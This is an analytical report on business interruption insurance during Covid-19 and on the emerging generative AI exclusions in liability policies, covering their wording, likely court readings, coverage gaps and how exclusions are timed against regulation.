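Business interruption insurance replaces the income a business loses while it can't operate and covers continuing costs such as rent. Insurers usually sell it as part of a property policy and usually pay only if physical loss or damage causes the interruption. For example, they would pay for the months a restaurant is closed after a kitchen fire, but not for income it loses because customers stay at home. Many American policies also cover closure by order of a public authority, but normally only if the order follows damage to nearby property.

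In 2020 the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, asked insurers about the terms of their business interruption cover. Insurers reported nearly eight million policies with this cover. Of these, 98% required physical loss and 83% excluded viruses, disease or pandemics, so at least 81% had both terms.

To claim, businesses had to show that a virus could cause physical loss or damage. Baker's *U.S. Covid 19 Insurance Litigation and the Future of Business Income Protection* sets out their two main arguments. Some said that an order to close had deprived them of their premises, which was a "physical loss of" property even if nothing was broken. Others said that the virus on surfaces and in ventilation systems had made the premises unsafe. Insurers replied that the policy wording required some structural alteration, and that cleaners could easily remove a virus.

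### The exclusion of 2006

The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, traces the American exclusion to the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. The Mandarin Oriental hotel in Hong Kong had business interruption cover that included pandemics, and it recovered $16 million from its insurer.

ISO filed its exclusion, CP 01 40, on 6 July 2006 and proposed that it take effect on 1 January 2007. A property policy with this endorsement does not cover losses from "any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" that can make people ill. The exclusion applies to every part of the policy, expressly including coverage for business income and for orders by public authorities. ISO's *Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus or Bacteria* (2006) is a matching endorsement for the package policies that small businesses buy.

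ISO gave its reasons in the circular announcing the filing, *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006). Property policies already excluded contamination as a form of pollution, but some courts read pollution exclusions narrowly. ISO acknowledged that people might disagree about whether a contaminated building was damaged. It feared that a pandemic would bring claims "contrary to policy intent" and argued that naming a specific risk could reduce disputes and litigation.

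The American Association of Insurance Services, a smaller drafting body with more than 600 insurers using its forms, announced its own version that November. Its exclusion went further than ISO's by naming losses from denial of access to property, Insurance Journal reported.

Both clauses were optional. Cincinnati and Erie, two large insurers of American businesses, generally sold policies without a virus exclusion, according to the Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker. Tom Baker, the law professor who interviewed lawyers about mass torts, set up this database of lawsuits over Covid-19 claims at the University of Pennsylvania.

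### The American lawsuits

The exclusion did not prevent lawsuits. By July 2020 businesses had filed more than 700, which Baker said was two or three times the usual number after a major hurricane. In Insurance Journal's *COVID Business Interruption Suits Top 700. Yep, That's A Lot* (2020), he explained that hurricane disputes are mostly about how much the insurer owes, which leaves room to settle. With Covid-19, insurers had decided not to pay at all unless a policy expressly granted the cover, so customers sued. By February 2023 there were nearly 2,400 suits, according to Foggan and Jankowski (2023), of the law firm Crowell & Moring. The courts had to decide because bills to make insurers pay retroactively failed, as did proposals for a federal pandemic backstop.

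Insurers usually responded with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the customer would lose even if everything it alleged were true. Baker's tracker recorded these results by March 2021:

| Court and policy | Motions granted | Motions denied | Insurers' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, virus exclusion | 125 | 5 | 96% |
| Federal, no virus exclusion | 56 | 10 | 85% |
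| State, virus exclusion | 18 | 11 | 62% |
| State, no virus exclusion | 7 | 15 | 32% |

In state and federal courts combined, insurers won 90% of the motions when the policy had an exclusion and 72% when it didn't. The exclusion nearly doubled their success rate in state courts but added only 11 points in federal courts, where insurers usually won without one. A denied motion only lets the case continue, so these figures understate how often insurers won in the end.

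Combining the tracker's figures with the NAIC's helps show whether the exclusion discouraged suits. About 17% of business interruption policies had no exclusion, but these made up 36% of the policies in motions that judges had decided. A policy without an exclusion was therefore nearly three times as likely as one with it to lead to such a ruling. The exclusion may not explain the whole gap, because large companies often have specially written policies and more money for lawyers. About two-thirds of the rulings still concerned policies with an exclusion, so ISO's hope of fewer disputes was at best partly fulfilled.

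The exclusion also seems to have made customers less likely to revise a dismissed complaint. Bender (2021), in *Update on Dismissals Without Prejudice*, looked at 30 cases in which the judge dismissed the complaint but let the customer revise it. Customers filed a revised complaint in nine of the 11 cases without an exclusion, but in five of the 19 with one. Most of the others appealed or took no further action.

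### Winning without the exclusion

Early results suggested that the exclusion would decide most cases, but insurers won most of the later motions without one as more judges accepted their argument about physical damage. At the end of October 2020, insurers had won 24 of 29 motions where the policy had a virus exclusion and only seven of 16 where it did not. The law firm SDV, which represents policyholders, reviewed more than 600 decisions over nearly two years and found that insurers won 85% of cases without a virus exclusion, compared with more than 90% of all cases.

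Slides by Shugrue, Stempel and colleagues (2021), in *Reinfection*, give preliminary results from a separate study in which Baker and two colleagues coded 484 rulings up to July 2021. In about 60% of the rulings, the court held that property damage requires a permanent structural alteration, and insurers won nearly all of those cases. The federal appeals court in St Louis took a similar approach in *Oral Surgeons v. Cincinnati*. The policy had no virus exclusion, but the dental practice lost because it had alleged only a government order to suspend work, not physical loss or damage.

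The choice of court also mattered. Insurers won 92% of the federal rulings in the study but 68% of the state ones. They had some control over where cases were heard, because an insurer from another state can often move a case to federal court. In January 2021, Baker's team counted 1,099 federal cases, 358 of which insurers had moved from state courts. The team knew it was missing hundreds of state cases, because state courts have no common electronic records, so national totals give too much weight to federal courts, where insurers did best.

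Two rulings by North Carolina's Supreme Court on 13 December 2024 are the clearest evidence that the virus exclusion could still decide a case. The court found that restaurants insured by Cincinnati, under policies without a virus exclusion, had suffered a "direct physical loss" when the government restricted their use. It also accepted that the clothing retailer Cato had adequately alleged a physical loss, but ruled against it because its Zurich policy excluded viral contamination.

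North Carolina is an exception. In 2022, policyholders won at the Vermont Supreme Court and before appeals panels in Louisiana, Pennsylvania and California, according to *The Biggest COVID-19 Business Interruption Rulings Of 2022* (Zigterman, 2023). But the highest courts of Louisiana and Pennsylvania later reversed the rulings in their states. In May 2024, California's Supreme Court held in *Another Planet v. Vigilant* that the presence of the virus does not generally cause physical loss or damage. By October, a court had applied that ruling to reject another claim, according to Law360's *Mealey's Coronavirus* (2024).

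An insurer with an exclusion therefore had two defences, and would usually have won with only the older one, the argument about physical damage. The exclusion made a difference in the minority of cases where a court rejected that argument. An insurer couldn't have known in 2006 how small that minority would be.

### How the exclusion helped some policyholders

Customers whose policies didn't contain ISO's exclusion also used it to argue that the industry wouldn't have needed a separate clause for viruses if "physical loss or damage" already left them out. The restaurant chain California Pizza Kitchen (2023) and other businesses made this point in a brief in the *Another Planet* case, and said Vigilant had chosen not to attach an exclusion that was widely available.

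ISO had partly prepared for this by stating in its endorsement that a loss isn't covered merely because the exclusion doesn't apply to it. But that statement binds only customers whose policies contain the endorsement. Other insurers could point instead to ISO's 2006 statement that property policies had not been a source of recovery for such losses. Shugrue and colleagues found that insurers made little use of the exclusion's drafting history, relying mainly on the words "physical loss or damage". They added that the history helps insurers that attached the exclusion and makes those without it look worse.

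Customers could use the same argument about AI. If an insurer leaves ISO's generative AI exclusion out of a general liability policy and then refuses an AI claim, the customer can say that the insurer knew how to exclude the loss and chose not to. The insurer may also be unable to argue, as insurers did in the pandemic, that there was no property damage. A wall that collapses because an AI system made a mistake in the drawings is clearly damaged, whereas a restaurant closed by a virus is still standing.

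Customers also challenged the wording of the exclusions. In September 2020 a federal court in Florida found that a virus exclusion used by the insurer The Hartford was ambiguous. A month later a federal court in California upheld another insurer's exclusion for any "pathogenic organism", but noted that its ruling might not apply to every virus exclusion.

In 2021 a New Hampshire trial court ruled for a hotel group against most of its insurers, whose policies excluded "microorganisms" without mentioning viruses. The court ruled for Axis, the one insurer whose exclusion named viruses, as Baker (2021) describes in *Second intermediate state court decision released today* and related posts. The state's Supreme Court reversed the ruling against the other insurers in 2023 because the virus had caused no physical loss or damage.

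### Britain's test case

Most small British businesses were no better insured than American ones. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat their customers, most policies for small and medium-sized businesses covered only interruption that followed property damage. Some had extensions for infectious disease or for public authorities preventing access to the premises. The wording of these extensions varied widely, and several insurers refused to pay when businesses claimed under them in 2020.

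The FCA found that the dispute might affect 700 types of policy, sold by 60 insurers to 370,000 policyholders. It chose 21 sample wordings from eight insurers and, with their agreement, took the case directly to the High Court, where it argued for the policyholders. Both sides agreed to leave out the ordinary clause requiring physical damage, according to LexBlog. The British judges therefore never considered the question that decided most American cases.

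In September 2020 the High Court found cover in 12 of the 21 wordings. The insurers and the FCA appealed directly to the Supreme Court, which ruled on 15 January 2021. It upheld those findings and found cover in two more wordings, for a total of 14 from six insurers.

Disease clauses typically covered losses from any case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the business. Insurers argued that the government would have closed the country even without the cases near any one pub or shop, so those cases had not caused the loss. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument, according to its summary of the judgment, *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). The judges accepted that the clause covered only cases within the radius. But they held that every case in the country by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure,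 so one case within 25 miles was enough. In the full judgment, they compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen could have done it, where each person helps cause the fall even though no one person's push is necessary.

The insurers also relied on "trends" clauses, which adjust a claim to reflect what the business would have earned without the insured event. Suppose a pub normally makes £50,000 in three months and makes nothing after the government closes it. An insurer might offer only £10,000, arguing that the pub would have made no more than that if it had stayed open, because the pandemic was keeping customers at home. The court held that insurers could not deduct losses that came from the same underlying cause as the insured event, so the pub would recover the full £50,000.

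To reach this result, the judges had to overrule a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel damaged in a hurricane. Lord Hamblen, who had made that decision, and Lord Leggatt, who had been one of the arbitrators in the dispute, wrote the main judgment.

According to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023), insurers had accepted 43,027 claims by 6 March 2023. They had paid £1.41 billion to settle 36,904 of them, an average of about £38,000 each, and £295 million in interim payments on others. Insurers had accepted about 12 claims for every 100 of the 370,000 policyholders, partly because many of the 700 policy types did not provide cover.

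The British insurers that paid did so because they had sold disease cover without a clause limiting it to local outbreaks, so thousands of customers could claim for one event. A standard pandemic exclusion would probably have spared them most of the £1.7 billion, if its wording had made clear that it overrode the disease cover.

The FCA's *Claims handling lessons learned from business interruption insurance* (2022) found that claims staff at some insurers could not easily look up all of their firm's policy wordings, which delayed payments.

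### Test cases and case-by-case rulings

Daniel Schwarcz, an American law professor, compared the two countries in *Redesigning Widespread Insurance Coverage Disputes* (2022). He summarized the article in *How To Get Unsettled Coverage Questions Into the State Courts* (2021), arguing that the American process "makes no sense". After a year and a half and thousands of suits, it still wasn't clear what insurers owed. He likened this to the decades of litigation over whether liability policies covered the clean-up of polluted sites. Britain had settled its main questions in months and given insurers guidance on similar policies that were not in the sample.

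He did not think the United States could copy the test case, because state law governs insurance contracts there and no national regulator has the FCA's role. Federal judges who face an unsettled question of state law can refer it to that state's supreme court. As a smaller change, he proposed letting the state's insurance regulator and attorney general request such referrals without arguing for either side.

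Federal courts preferred to predict how state courts would rule on pandemic business interruption coverage rather than refer the questions to them. *Federal Courts' Recalcitrance in Refusing to Certify State Law COVID-19 Business Interruption*, in the *Texas Law Review*, criticises eight federal appeals courts for doing this. The Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker's *Another leading insurance law professor criticizes the federal courts' rush to judgment* (2021) describes the Sixth Circuit deciding a question of Ohio law while Ohio's Supreme Court was considering a closely related one.

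Most state supreme courts that took up the issue agreed with the federal judges' predictions and ruled for insurers, as Ohio's did in December 2022. North Carolina's did not, although federal judges applying its law had earlier ruled for insurers. The critics could reply that hundreds of federal rulings influenced the state judges, and that those rulings should not have come first. Knutsen and Stempel (2021) argue that insurers encouraged courts to rush to judgment by attacking the case for coverage early, and that policyholders had a much stronger case than judges recognised.

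The British test case settled what the clauses meant but not how much each business would receive. In August 2021, Westlaw Today's *How the UK and US are dealing with COVID-19 related insurance claims* reported that insurers were still disputing whether the pandemic was one claim, subject to one policy limit, or many. Businesses with no pandemic cover were suing the brokers who had arranged their policies.

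Neither system would have been needed on this scale if the policies had been clear. The American experience shows that a standard exclusion clarifies only part of a policy. Judges could apply "any virus" easily enough, but insurers had left the much older phrase "physical loss or damage" undefined.

### The exclusions of 2020

The pandemic led insurers to write more exclusions, but mainly outside the United States, where ISO's exclusion was already in place. ISO's parent, Verisk, instead published two optional endorsements that paid limited amounts when authorities ordered a business to close or quarantine. One also applied when authorities shut down public transport. Verisk left insurers to file the forms with state regulators.

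In March 2020, the LMA in London published LMA 5393, a communicable disease exclusion for property policies. It restates that the policy covers physical loss or damage, then excludes any loss arising from a communicable disease or from the fear or threat of one, even if something else contributed. American insurers were about to use both points as defences. The exclusion is broader than ISO's and leaves less room for a customer to argue that the government's order, not the virus, caused the loss. American policyholders tried that argument against ISO's wording with very little success, according to Shugrue and colleagues.

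A separate clause, LMA 5503, followed for property reinsurance treaties. It excludes communicable disease but still covers physical damage from listed causes such as fire and windstorm, and the income lost as a result. If a hotel burned down during an outbreak, the disease alone would therefore not stop its insurer from recovering from reinsurers. By the January 2021 renewals, reinsurers had made such exclusions a normal term of property treaties. A British insurer that kept a broad disease extension after that would have had to bear the claims without reinsurance, as primary insurers did with terrorism in 2002.

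The new clauses could not affect losses under older treaties. In 2024 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the pandemic was a "catastrophe" under a reinsurance treaty that the insurer Covéa had bought before Covid-19. Its reinsurer therefore had to share the cost of claims from nurseries that the government had closed in 2020.

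## Why AI exclusions differ from policy to policy

Two businesses whose insurers both exclude AI can lose very different cover, which lawyers call fragmentation. Insurers describe the same risk in different words, treat the same loss differently in general liability, professional liability, directors' liability and cyber policies, and follow different practices in different countries.

### What the clauses say

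ISO's broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that has learned from data and has the "ability to create content or responses". It gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples of what such a system can create. The other two general liability forms, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08, use the same definition but remove less cover. PropertyCasualty360 prints all three. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* and a Gallagher client alert both describe CG 40 47 as also excluding injury "attributable to" generative AI, but those words aren't in ISO's text.

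The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it did in a particular case or who runs it. Insuraviews' presenters told the Big "I" that the definitions they had seen do not distinguish a company's own AI tools from its suppliers', and they predicted a "broad sweep" when claims arrive.

Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to AI in general, which it defines as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Policyholder Pulse, a blog by the law firm Pillsbury, points out that this could include software that companies were using long before ChatGPT. Most of the definition matches the one in the European Union's AI Act, but Berkley's is wider because it omits the Act's condition that the system be designed to work with some autonomy.

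Berkley also excludes claims over what a company has said about AI. The full text, published in National Law Review, lists statements about AI plans, promises made by a chatbot, and any assessment of the threat that AI poses to the business, including from competitors. A company that has never used AI could therefore lose cover for a shareholder suit accusing it of playing down the threat from its rivals' AI.

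Other insurers wrote their own definitions. Reuters' *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) found that Frederick Mutual had defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia defined generative AI as the content a tool produces, not the tool itself, and later withdrew the filing. Hamilton's exclusion, quoted in Policyholder Pulse, applies to claims "in any way involving" generative AI, which requires a looser connection between the claim and the AI than ISO's wording does. But Hamilton's definition of generative AI is narrower, because the system must produce its output in response to a user's prompt. The clause lists Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in 2024, as an example.

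AI exclusions vary partly because policies cover different things. Claims against directors are often about what they told investors, so an exclusion in a D&O policy has to mention statements, while one in a general liability policy only has to mention injury and damage. Licensed insurers, unlike surplus-lines insurers, also need wording that state regulators will accept. The Insuraviews presenters said regulators had rejected AI exclusions for being too broad, defining generative AI poorly and taking away the insurer's duty to defend the customer in court. Drafters in every line of insurance have also had to choose among competing definitions of AI.

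### How courts read "arising out of"

*The New AI Coverage Fight*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, warns that "arising out of" is often broader than businesspeople expect, and that an exclusion can apply even if AI was not the only cause of the loss. Two state supreme courts have read the phrase broadly. In *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty* (2005), cities had sued a gun maker whose policies excluded injury arising out of its products. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the insurers, holding that the phrase requires more than a coincidence but less than proximate cause, the close link between an act and a harm that plaintiffs must usually show in injury cases.

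In *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court explained that "arising out of" requires only that the harm would not have happened without the excluded thing. The exclusion in that case said "due to" instead, which the court held requires a more direct link. A difference of two or three words can therefore determine whether the insurer pays.

Other rules favour the customer. Courts read exclusions narrowly and, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, interpret words as an ordinary person would. Policyholder Pulse reports that insurers have lost when the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct, or when some allegations did not unambiguously fall within the exclusion. If one claim in a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit.

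Pillsbury's lawyers also suggest policyholders argue that a very broad AI exclusion would make the policy illusory. If a company uses AI in nearly everything it does, excluding every claim connected to AI would remove most of the coverage it paid for, and courts have refused to read exclusions that way. The argument is strongest for technology companies and against clauses like Berkley's. It is weak against CG 40 48, which leaves bodily injury and property damage covered. Pillsbury and Jones Day both write for policyholders, and an insurer's lawyer would give more weight to rulings like *Taurus*.

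### A contractor's estimate

Rosanes reports that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job could have a later claim excluded. Cost estimating was contractors' most common use of AI, at 24%, in a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan.

Whether CG 40 47 excludes a claim depends on what caused the accident. Suppose a chatbot reads the drawings and counts 40 anchors for a balcony railing that needs 60. The crew installs 40, the railing gives way and someone falls. The accident would not have happened without the chatbot's count, so the exclusion probably applies. But if the count was right and a passer-by fell into a trench that the crew had left uncovered, the AI estimate played no part in the accident and the insurer should pay.

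Even in the railing case, the insurer may have to pay for the defence at first. In many states it must decide whether to defend by comparing the complaint with the policy. The injured person will probably accuse the contractor of failing to check the work, and may not know that AI was involved. The contractor could also argue that ISO chose not to exclude careless supervision of AI, because the assault exclusion in the same ISO package expressly includes negligent hiring, training and supervision, while the AI exclusion has no such list. An insurer would reply that "arising out of" is broad enough without such a list.

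An exclusion can also apply when the link between AI and the claim is more remote. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes a white paper on companies that use AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's output contributed to a later injury, the insurer could deny that claim. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* likewise warns that incidental use of AI may be enough to trigger an exclusion, even if the policyholder bought the tool from another company.

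### A camera that passes faulty goods

Lyons's example of a badly calibrated vision system is harder. Suppose it inspects metal brackets and misses cracks throughout a run of 5,000, and some of the brackets later break and injure people. A general liability policy doesn't normally pay to replace the faulty brackets, so the question is who pays for the injuries.

The camera's software learned from data, so it meets half of ISO's definition, but its only output is "pass" or "fail". An insurer would call that a "response", while the manufacturer would argue that the form is headed "generative" and that its examples are all things people read, watch, hear or run. The Big "I" makes the same distinction in its article on the ISO forms, saying that ordinary AI processes data and makes decisions while generative AI creates new content. If a court found both readings reasonable, it would normally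 choose the manufacturer's.

The same mistake with the same bracket might not be insured if the factory used a different model. Many general-purpose AI models can inspect a photograph and also write an essay. If the factory had connected one of them to its camera, the system would have the "ability" to create content even though the factory only asked it for "pass" or "fail". An insurer could also argue that generative AI was involved earlier if, for example, an engineer had used it to write the calibration code.

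Lyons describes the ISO forms as insurers' first move against AI losses, but one of them, CG 40 47, may not exclude the loss in his example. Berkley's definition would include that loss because the camera's pass counts as a decision, while Hamilton's probably would not because nobody prompts the camera.

### An agent that acts on its own

Suppose a landlord gives an AI agent control of a building's heating. Over a cold weekend, the agent turns off the heat in an empty flat to save energy, without writing anything for anyone to read. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the stock of the shop below.

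If the agent runs on a large language model, it can create content, so it fits ISO's definition even though content played no part in the loss. CG 40 47 would probably exclude the shop's claim. A British underwriter, however, told Insurance Insider that American forms do not effectively reach AI agents. That doubt makes more sense for an agent trained only to run heating equipment, because it can't write anything, and its command to the boiler raises the same question as the camera's "pass".

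The table compares the clauses as if Berkley's and Hamilton's were in policies that would otherwise pay, but Berkley's is for specialty policies that seldom cover physical injury.

| Clause | Railing with too few anchors | Cracked brackets | Burst pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Probably excluded | Depends on the model behind the camera | Probably excluded if the agent uses a language model |
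| CG 40 48 | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Probably excluded if the job was finished | Depends on the model behind the camera | Outside this type of policy |
| Hamilton | Probably excluded | Probably not excluded | Unclear, since nobody may have prompted the agent |
| Berkley | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Philadelphia's withdrawn definition, which Reuters found baffling, would have been fairly easy to apply to the last two losses. Neither the brackets nor the burst pipe involved AI-generated content in any ordinary sense, so the insurer would probably have had to pay for both.

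### Losses that no policy covers

Each insurer narrows its own policy without seeing the customer's other policies. Fenwick calls the result "gap risk" and says that whether a loss is insured depends less on the technology than on how the person suing describes the harm. If applicants sue because a hiring tool rejected them for their age, the claim falls under the company's employment practices insurance. If investors sue because the company told them the tool was unbiased, the claim falls under its directors and officers (D&O) policy.

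Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent wrongly cancels 300 customers' orders, and the customers sue for lost profits. Each of the wholesaler's insurers could correctly refuse the claim under its own policy. The general liability insurer can refuse because nobody was injured and no property was damaged, and the cyber insurer because nobody broke into the system. If the wholesaler has E&O cover, that insurer may say that filling orders is not a professional service, or rely on an AI exclusion. D&O insurance is mainly for claims about how managers run the company, and Berkley's clause would exclude this claim anyway.

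A factory can have a similar gap in its coverage. *When Machines Make Decisions*, by the insurance broker IMA, describes attackers who corrupt the data behind an AI system so that it misses defects. The attack could cause lost production, a recall and claims from other people all at once. Cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury, so the factory would need its general liability policy to cover injured customers' claims, and that policy may exclude AI or cyberattacks.

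Cyber policies are the most stable source of AI cover for now, according to Fenwick, and some cyber insurers have confirmed that they cover deepfake fraud. For the remaining gaps, Fenwick suggests a captive, an insurance company that the business owns, which can pay when other policies exclude a loss. A captive mostly pays with its owner's money, so it spreads the cost over time without passing much of the risk to anyone else.

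An insurer can also refuse an AI claim under a policy that has no AI exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge freed Meta's insurers from defending thousands of suits over harm to children, because the suits described deliberate acts and general liability policies cover accidents. Shumaker expects insurers to make the same argument about companies that chose to deploy AI. The argument looks weak against the landlord, who was trying to save energy and did not intend to flood a shop, but it would be stronger against a developer accused of designing a chatbot to keep children talking.

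Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* says it is uncertain whether standard liability policies cover harm done by AI agents. It notes that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, has bought a special policy covering false statements and unauthorised actions.

### Definitions in London

London's drafters also have several definitions to choose from. In his April 2026 presentation to the LMA's Wordings Forum, Hopkins compared definitions of AI from the EU, the guidance for British judges and a panel of British legal experts, among others. LMA publications supplied two more, one for AI in general and one for generative AI. Hopkins then showed a specimen definition that matches, word for word, one that the American insurer Berkley had written for its specialty policies within the previous year.

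The slides also list questions for underwriters to ask before selling a policy, such as who checks the AI's output, what qualifications those people have and whether clients agreed to the use of their data. According to Francis-Pike and colleagues, some insurers are considering a similar approach that would base cover and price on how well a company controls its AI.

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) describes its model clauses as "purely illustrative" in *Casualty Clash Excess of Loss Reinsurance Agreement Language Published* (2026). For cyber war exclusions, however, the LMA assesses underwriters' own clauses against Lloyd's requirements. The wording of these clauses varies, but they all have to meet the same minimum.

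### One wording or many

Nobody yet knows which AI losses will be common, and insurers can learn more if some exclude all AI, others exclude only generative AI and others exclude nothing. Variety also limits the damage from a drafting mistake. If every insurer used ISO's definition and a state's highest court decided that a camera's "pass" is not a "response", they would all have the wrong clause at once.

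Customers can also benefit from variety in wording. Shumaker says wording is easiest to change while it is new. Jones Day advises companies to ask insurers to delete the exclusion, or at least the phrase "arising out of", and to add exceptions for incidental use of AI. Such an exception might save the contractor's cover for the railing. But small firms get little of this benefit and bear most of the burden of variety, because they rarely have the bargaining power to get such changes and few can afford a lawyer to compare four policies.

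A common wording would let brokers compare policies by price, and one court ruling would guide thousands of customers. Using the same definition in policies and reinsurance treaties would also keep insurers from covering losses that their reinsurers exclude. Suppose an insurer uses CG 40 47, which excludes generative AI, but its reinsurance treaty uses Berkley's broader definition of AI. If a court decides that the factory's camera isn't generative, the insurer has to pay the injured customers. The reinsurer then refuses its share because the camera is still AI, and the insurer bears the whole loss.

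A shared definition alone would bring much of this certainty while still letting insurers choose how much to exclude, as ISO's three forms already do. The Covid-19 cases suggest that standard wording has limits, since many insurers used the phrase "physical loss or damage" and judges in different states disagreed about what it meant.

General liability wording seems to be converging. The Insuraviews presenters found that most definitions in the 2026 filings align with ISO's, although some add autonomous agents. They expect insurers to divide into those that exclude AI completely and those that keep cover for AI uses that the customer discloses and can document. If so, policies would define AI more similarly but contain more exceptions. The ISO forms do not standardize D&O and professional policies, where the broadest exclusions have appeared.

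### No ruling yet

No court ruling on the meaning of an AI exclusion had come to light by early December 2026. In July, Alana McMullin told Jergler that there had been no bellwether case, an early case that shows how others are likely to be decided. The delay is unsurprising, since ISO's forms date only from January 2026 and a ruling requires a loss, a refusal to pay and a lawsuit over the refusal.

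A federal ruling in Massachusetts on a different exclusion shows how a judge might interpret the word "responses". In February 2026, in *Nichole Sliney Realty Team v. Mount Vernon Fire*, an insurer tried to avoid covering a copyright suit against an estate agency by citing an exclusion for embezzling "funds, account information or other property". Nossaman's *Judge Applies Well Established Rules of Policy Interpretation to Narrow the Reach* explains that the judge read "property" in light of the words around it, which concerned money and deliberate wrongdoing. A reading that covered every kind of property would have made the listed examples pointless. Mondaq reports that the insurer had to defend the agency and pay its legal fees for the coverage dispute.

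A manufacturer could use the same reasoning to argue that a "response" must resemble text, images or code. But the examples in ISO's form are explicitly not exhaustive, so the insurer would have a stronger counterargument than Mount Vernon had.

McMullin thinks the first disputes may come from D&O and E&O policies. If so, a court could interpret Berkley's wording before ISO's. A ruling that a hiring tool is "artificial intelligence" under Berkley's definition would not settle whether a factory camera is "generative" under ISO's.

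## Whether exclusions come before or after regulation

Governments can respond to a new risk with hazard rules, which regulate the dangerous activity or product itself, with wording rules, which regulate what insurers may or must say in their policies, or with a public backstop, as they did for terrorism. The order differs for each, so exclusions for one risk can come after one form of regulation and before another.

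For each of five risks, the table compares the first standard-form exclusion with the first major regulation of each type. Almost every American state routinely reviews policy forms, so the table includes a wording rule only if officials aimed it at that risk.

| Risk | First standard-form exclusion | Hazard rules | Wording rules | Public backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Mid-1980s | December 1971, in US workplaces | None | None |
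| Terrorism, United States | December 2001 | November 2001, in airports | Early 2002, by states | November 2002 |
| Cyber | November 2003 (London marine), May 2014 (ISO) | 2003, for US health and financial data | July 2017 and July 2019, in Britain | None of its own |
| Pandemic | July 2006 | March 2020, closure orders | Bills failed in 2020 | Bills failed in 2020 |
| AI | July 2025 | February 2025, in the EU | None by early December 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

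The dates in the hazard column required the most judgment. Terrorism was already a crime, so the column uses the date of the federal airport security law that Congress passed ten weeks after the attacks. Quarantine laws are centuries old, so the column uses the 2020 closure orders, which cost businesses their income. Hazard rules came before exclusions for four of the five risks, but the gap ranged from a few weeks to more than a dozen years, which suggests that the rules don't set the timing of exclusions.

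### Asbestos and drinking water

In December 1971 the new federal workplace safety agency set an emergency limit on asbestos dust, which protected workers only from then on. Insurers wrote their asbestos exclusions in the 1980s in response to lawsuits from people like Clarence Borel, who had breathed the dust for decades before there was any federal limit. They would probably have written the same exclusions without the 1971 rule. Regulation also continued long after the exclusions, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported, in March 2024.

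A hazard rule for PFAS could itself create insured losses. PFAS are a large family of long-lasting chemicals that manufacturers have used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. They have reached drinking water in many places, and studies have linked some of them to cancer and other diseases.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | The EPA advises a maximum of 70 parts per trillion for the two best-known PFAS in drinking water, without binding force |
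| 2018 | New Jersey sets the first binding state limit on a PFAS chemical, and federal courts group the firefighting foam lawsuits together |
| October 2021 | The EPA announces that it will propose national limits |
| March 2023 | The EPA proposes them |
| May 2023 | Edition date of ISO's PFAS exclusion for general liability, CG 40 32 |
| June 2023 | The manufacturer 3M agrees to pay water suppliers more than $10 billion |
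| April 2024 | The EPA sets binding limits, at 4 parts per trillion for the two best-known chemicals |

A town whose water contained 20 parts per trillion of one of those two chemicals had no reason to act under the 2016 advice. Under the 2024 rule it has to install filters, and it can sue the manufacturer for the cost. The manufacturer may then claim that cost from its insurers. The EPA estimated the national cost of complying at about $1.5 billion a year.

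ISO's PFAS exclusion came eleven months before the binding national limits on PFAS in drinking water, and some insurers were using their own PFAS clauses even earlier. But ISO's drafters had known since at least 2021 that the limits were coming, and water suppliers were already suing. Insurers seem to have been responding both to the expected rule and to lawsuits that didn't depend on it. The rule has since become less certain, but the exclusions remain. In May 2025 the EPA said it would keep the limits on the two best-known chemicals, give water suppliers until 2031 to meet them, and withdraw the limits on the others.

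### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the one case in which insurance cover, exclusions and a government backstop appeared at almost the same time, before any accident at an American commercial reactor. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954. Reactor makers and electricity companies told Congress that they would not risk bankruptcy over one accident, and insurers told it how much cover they could provide. A government study in March 1957 estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage.

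Insurers responded by forming pools, in which many companies each committed a fixed amount to one shared policy. The pools offered $60 million of liability cover per reactor, an exceptional sum at the time. Around the same time, insurers excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary policies. President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957. It committed the government to pay up to $500 million on top of the pools' cover and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

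The nuclear exclusion helped make the pools possible. An insurer that committed $1 million to a pool could be confident of losing no more than that only if its homeowners' and factory policies didn't also pay for the same accident. Customers lost little, because the pools' policy protected anyone who might be liable, including suppliers. A family living near a reactor could not claim on its home insurance for contamination but could claim against the reactor's liability insurance.

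Private insurers were willing to cover nuclear power before the government stepped in, but only up to $60 million. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly describes a private market that would not insure it at any price until then.

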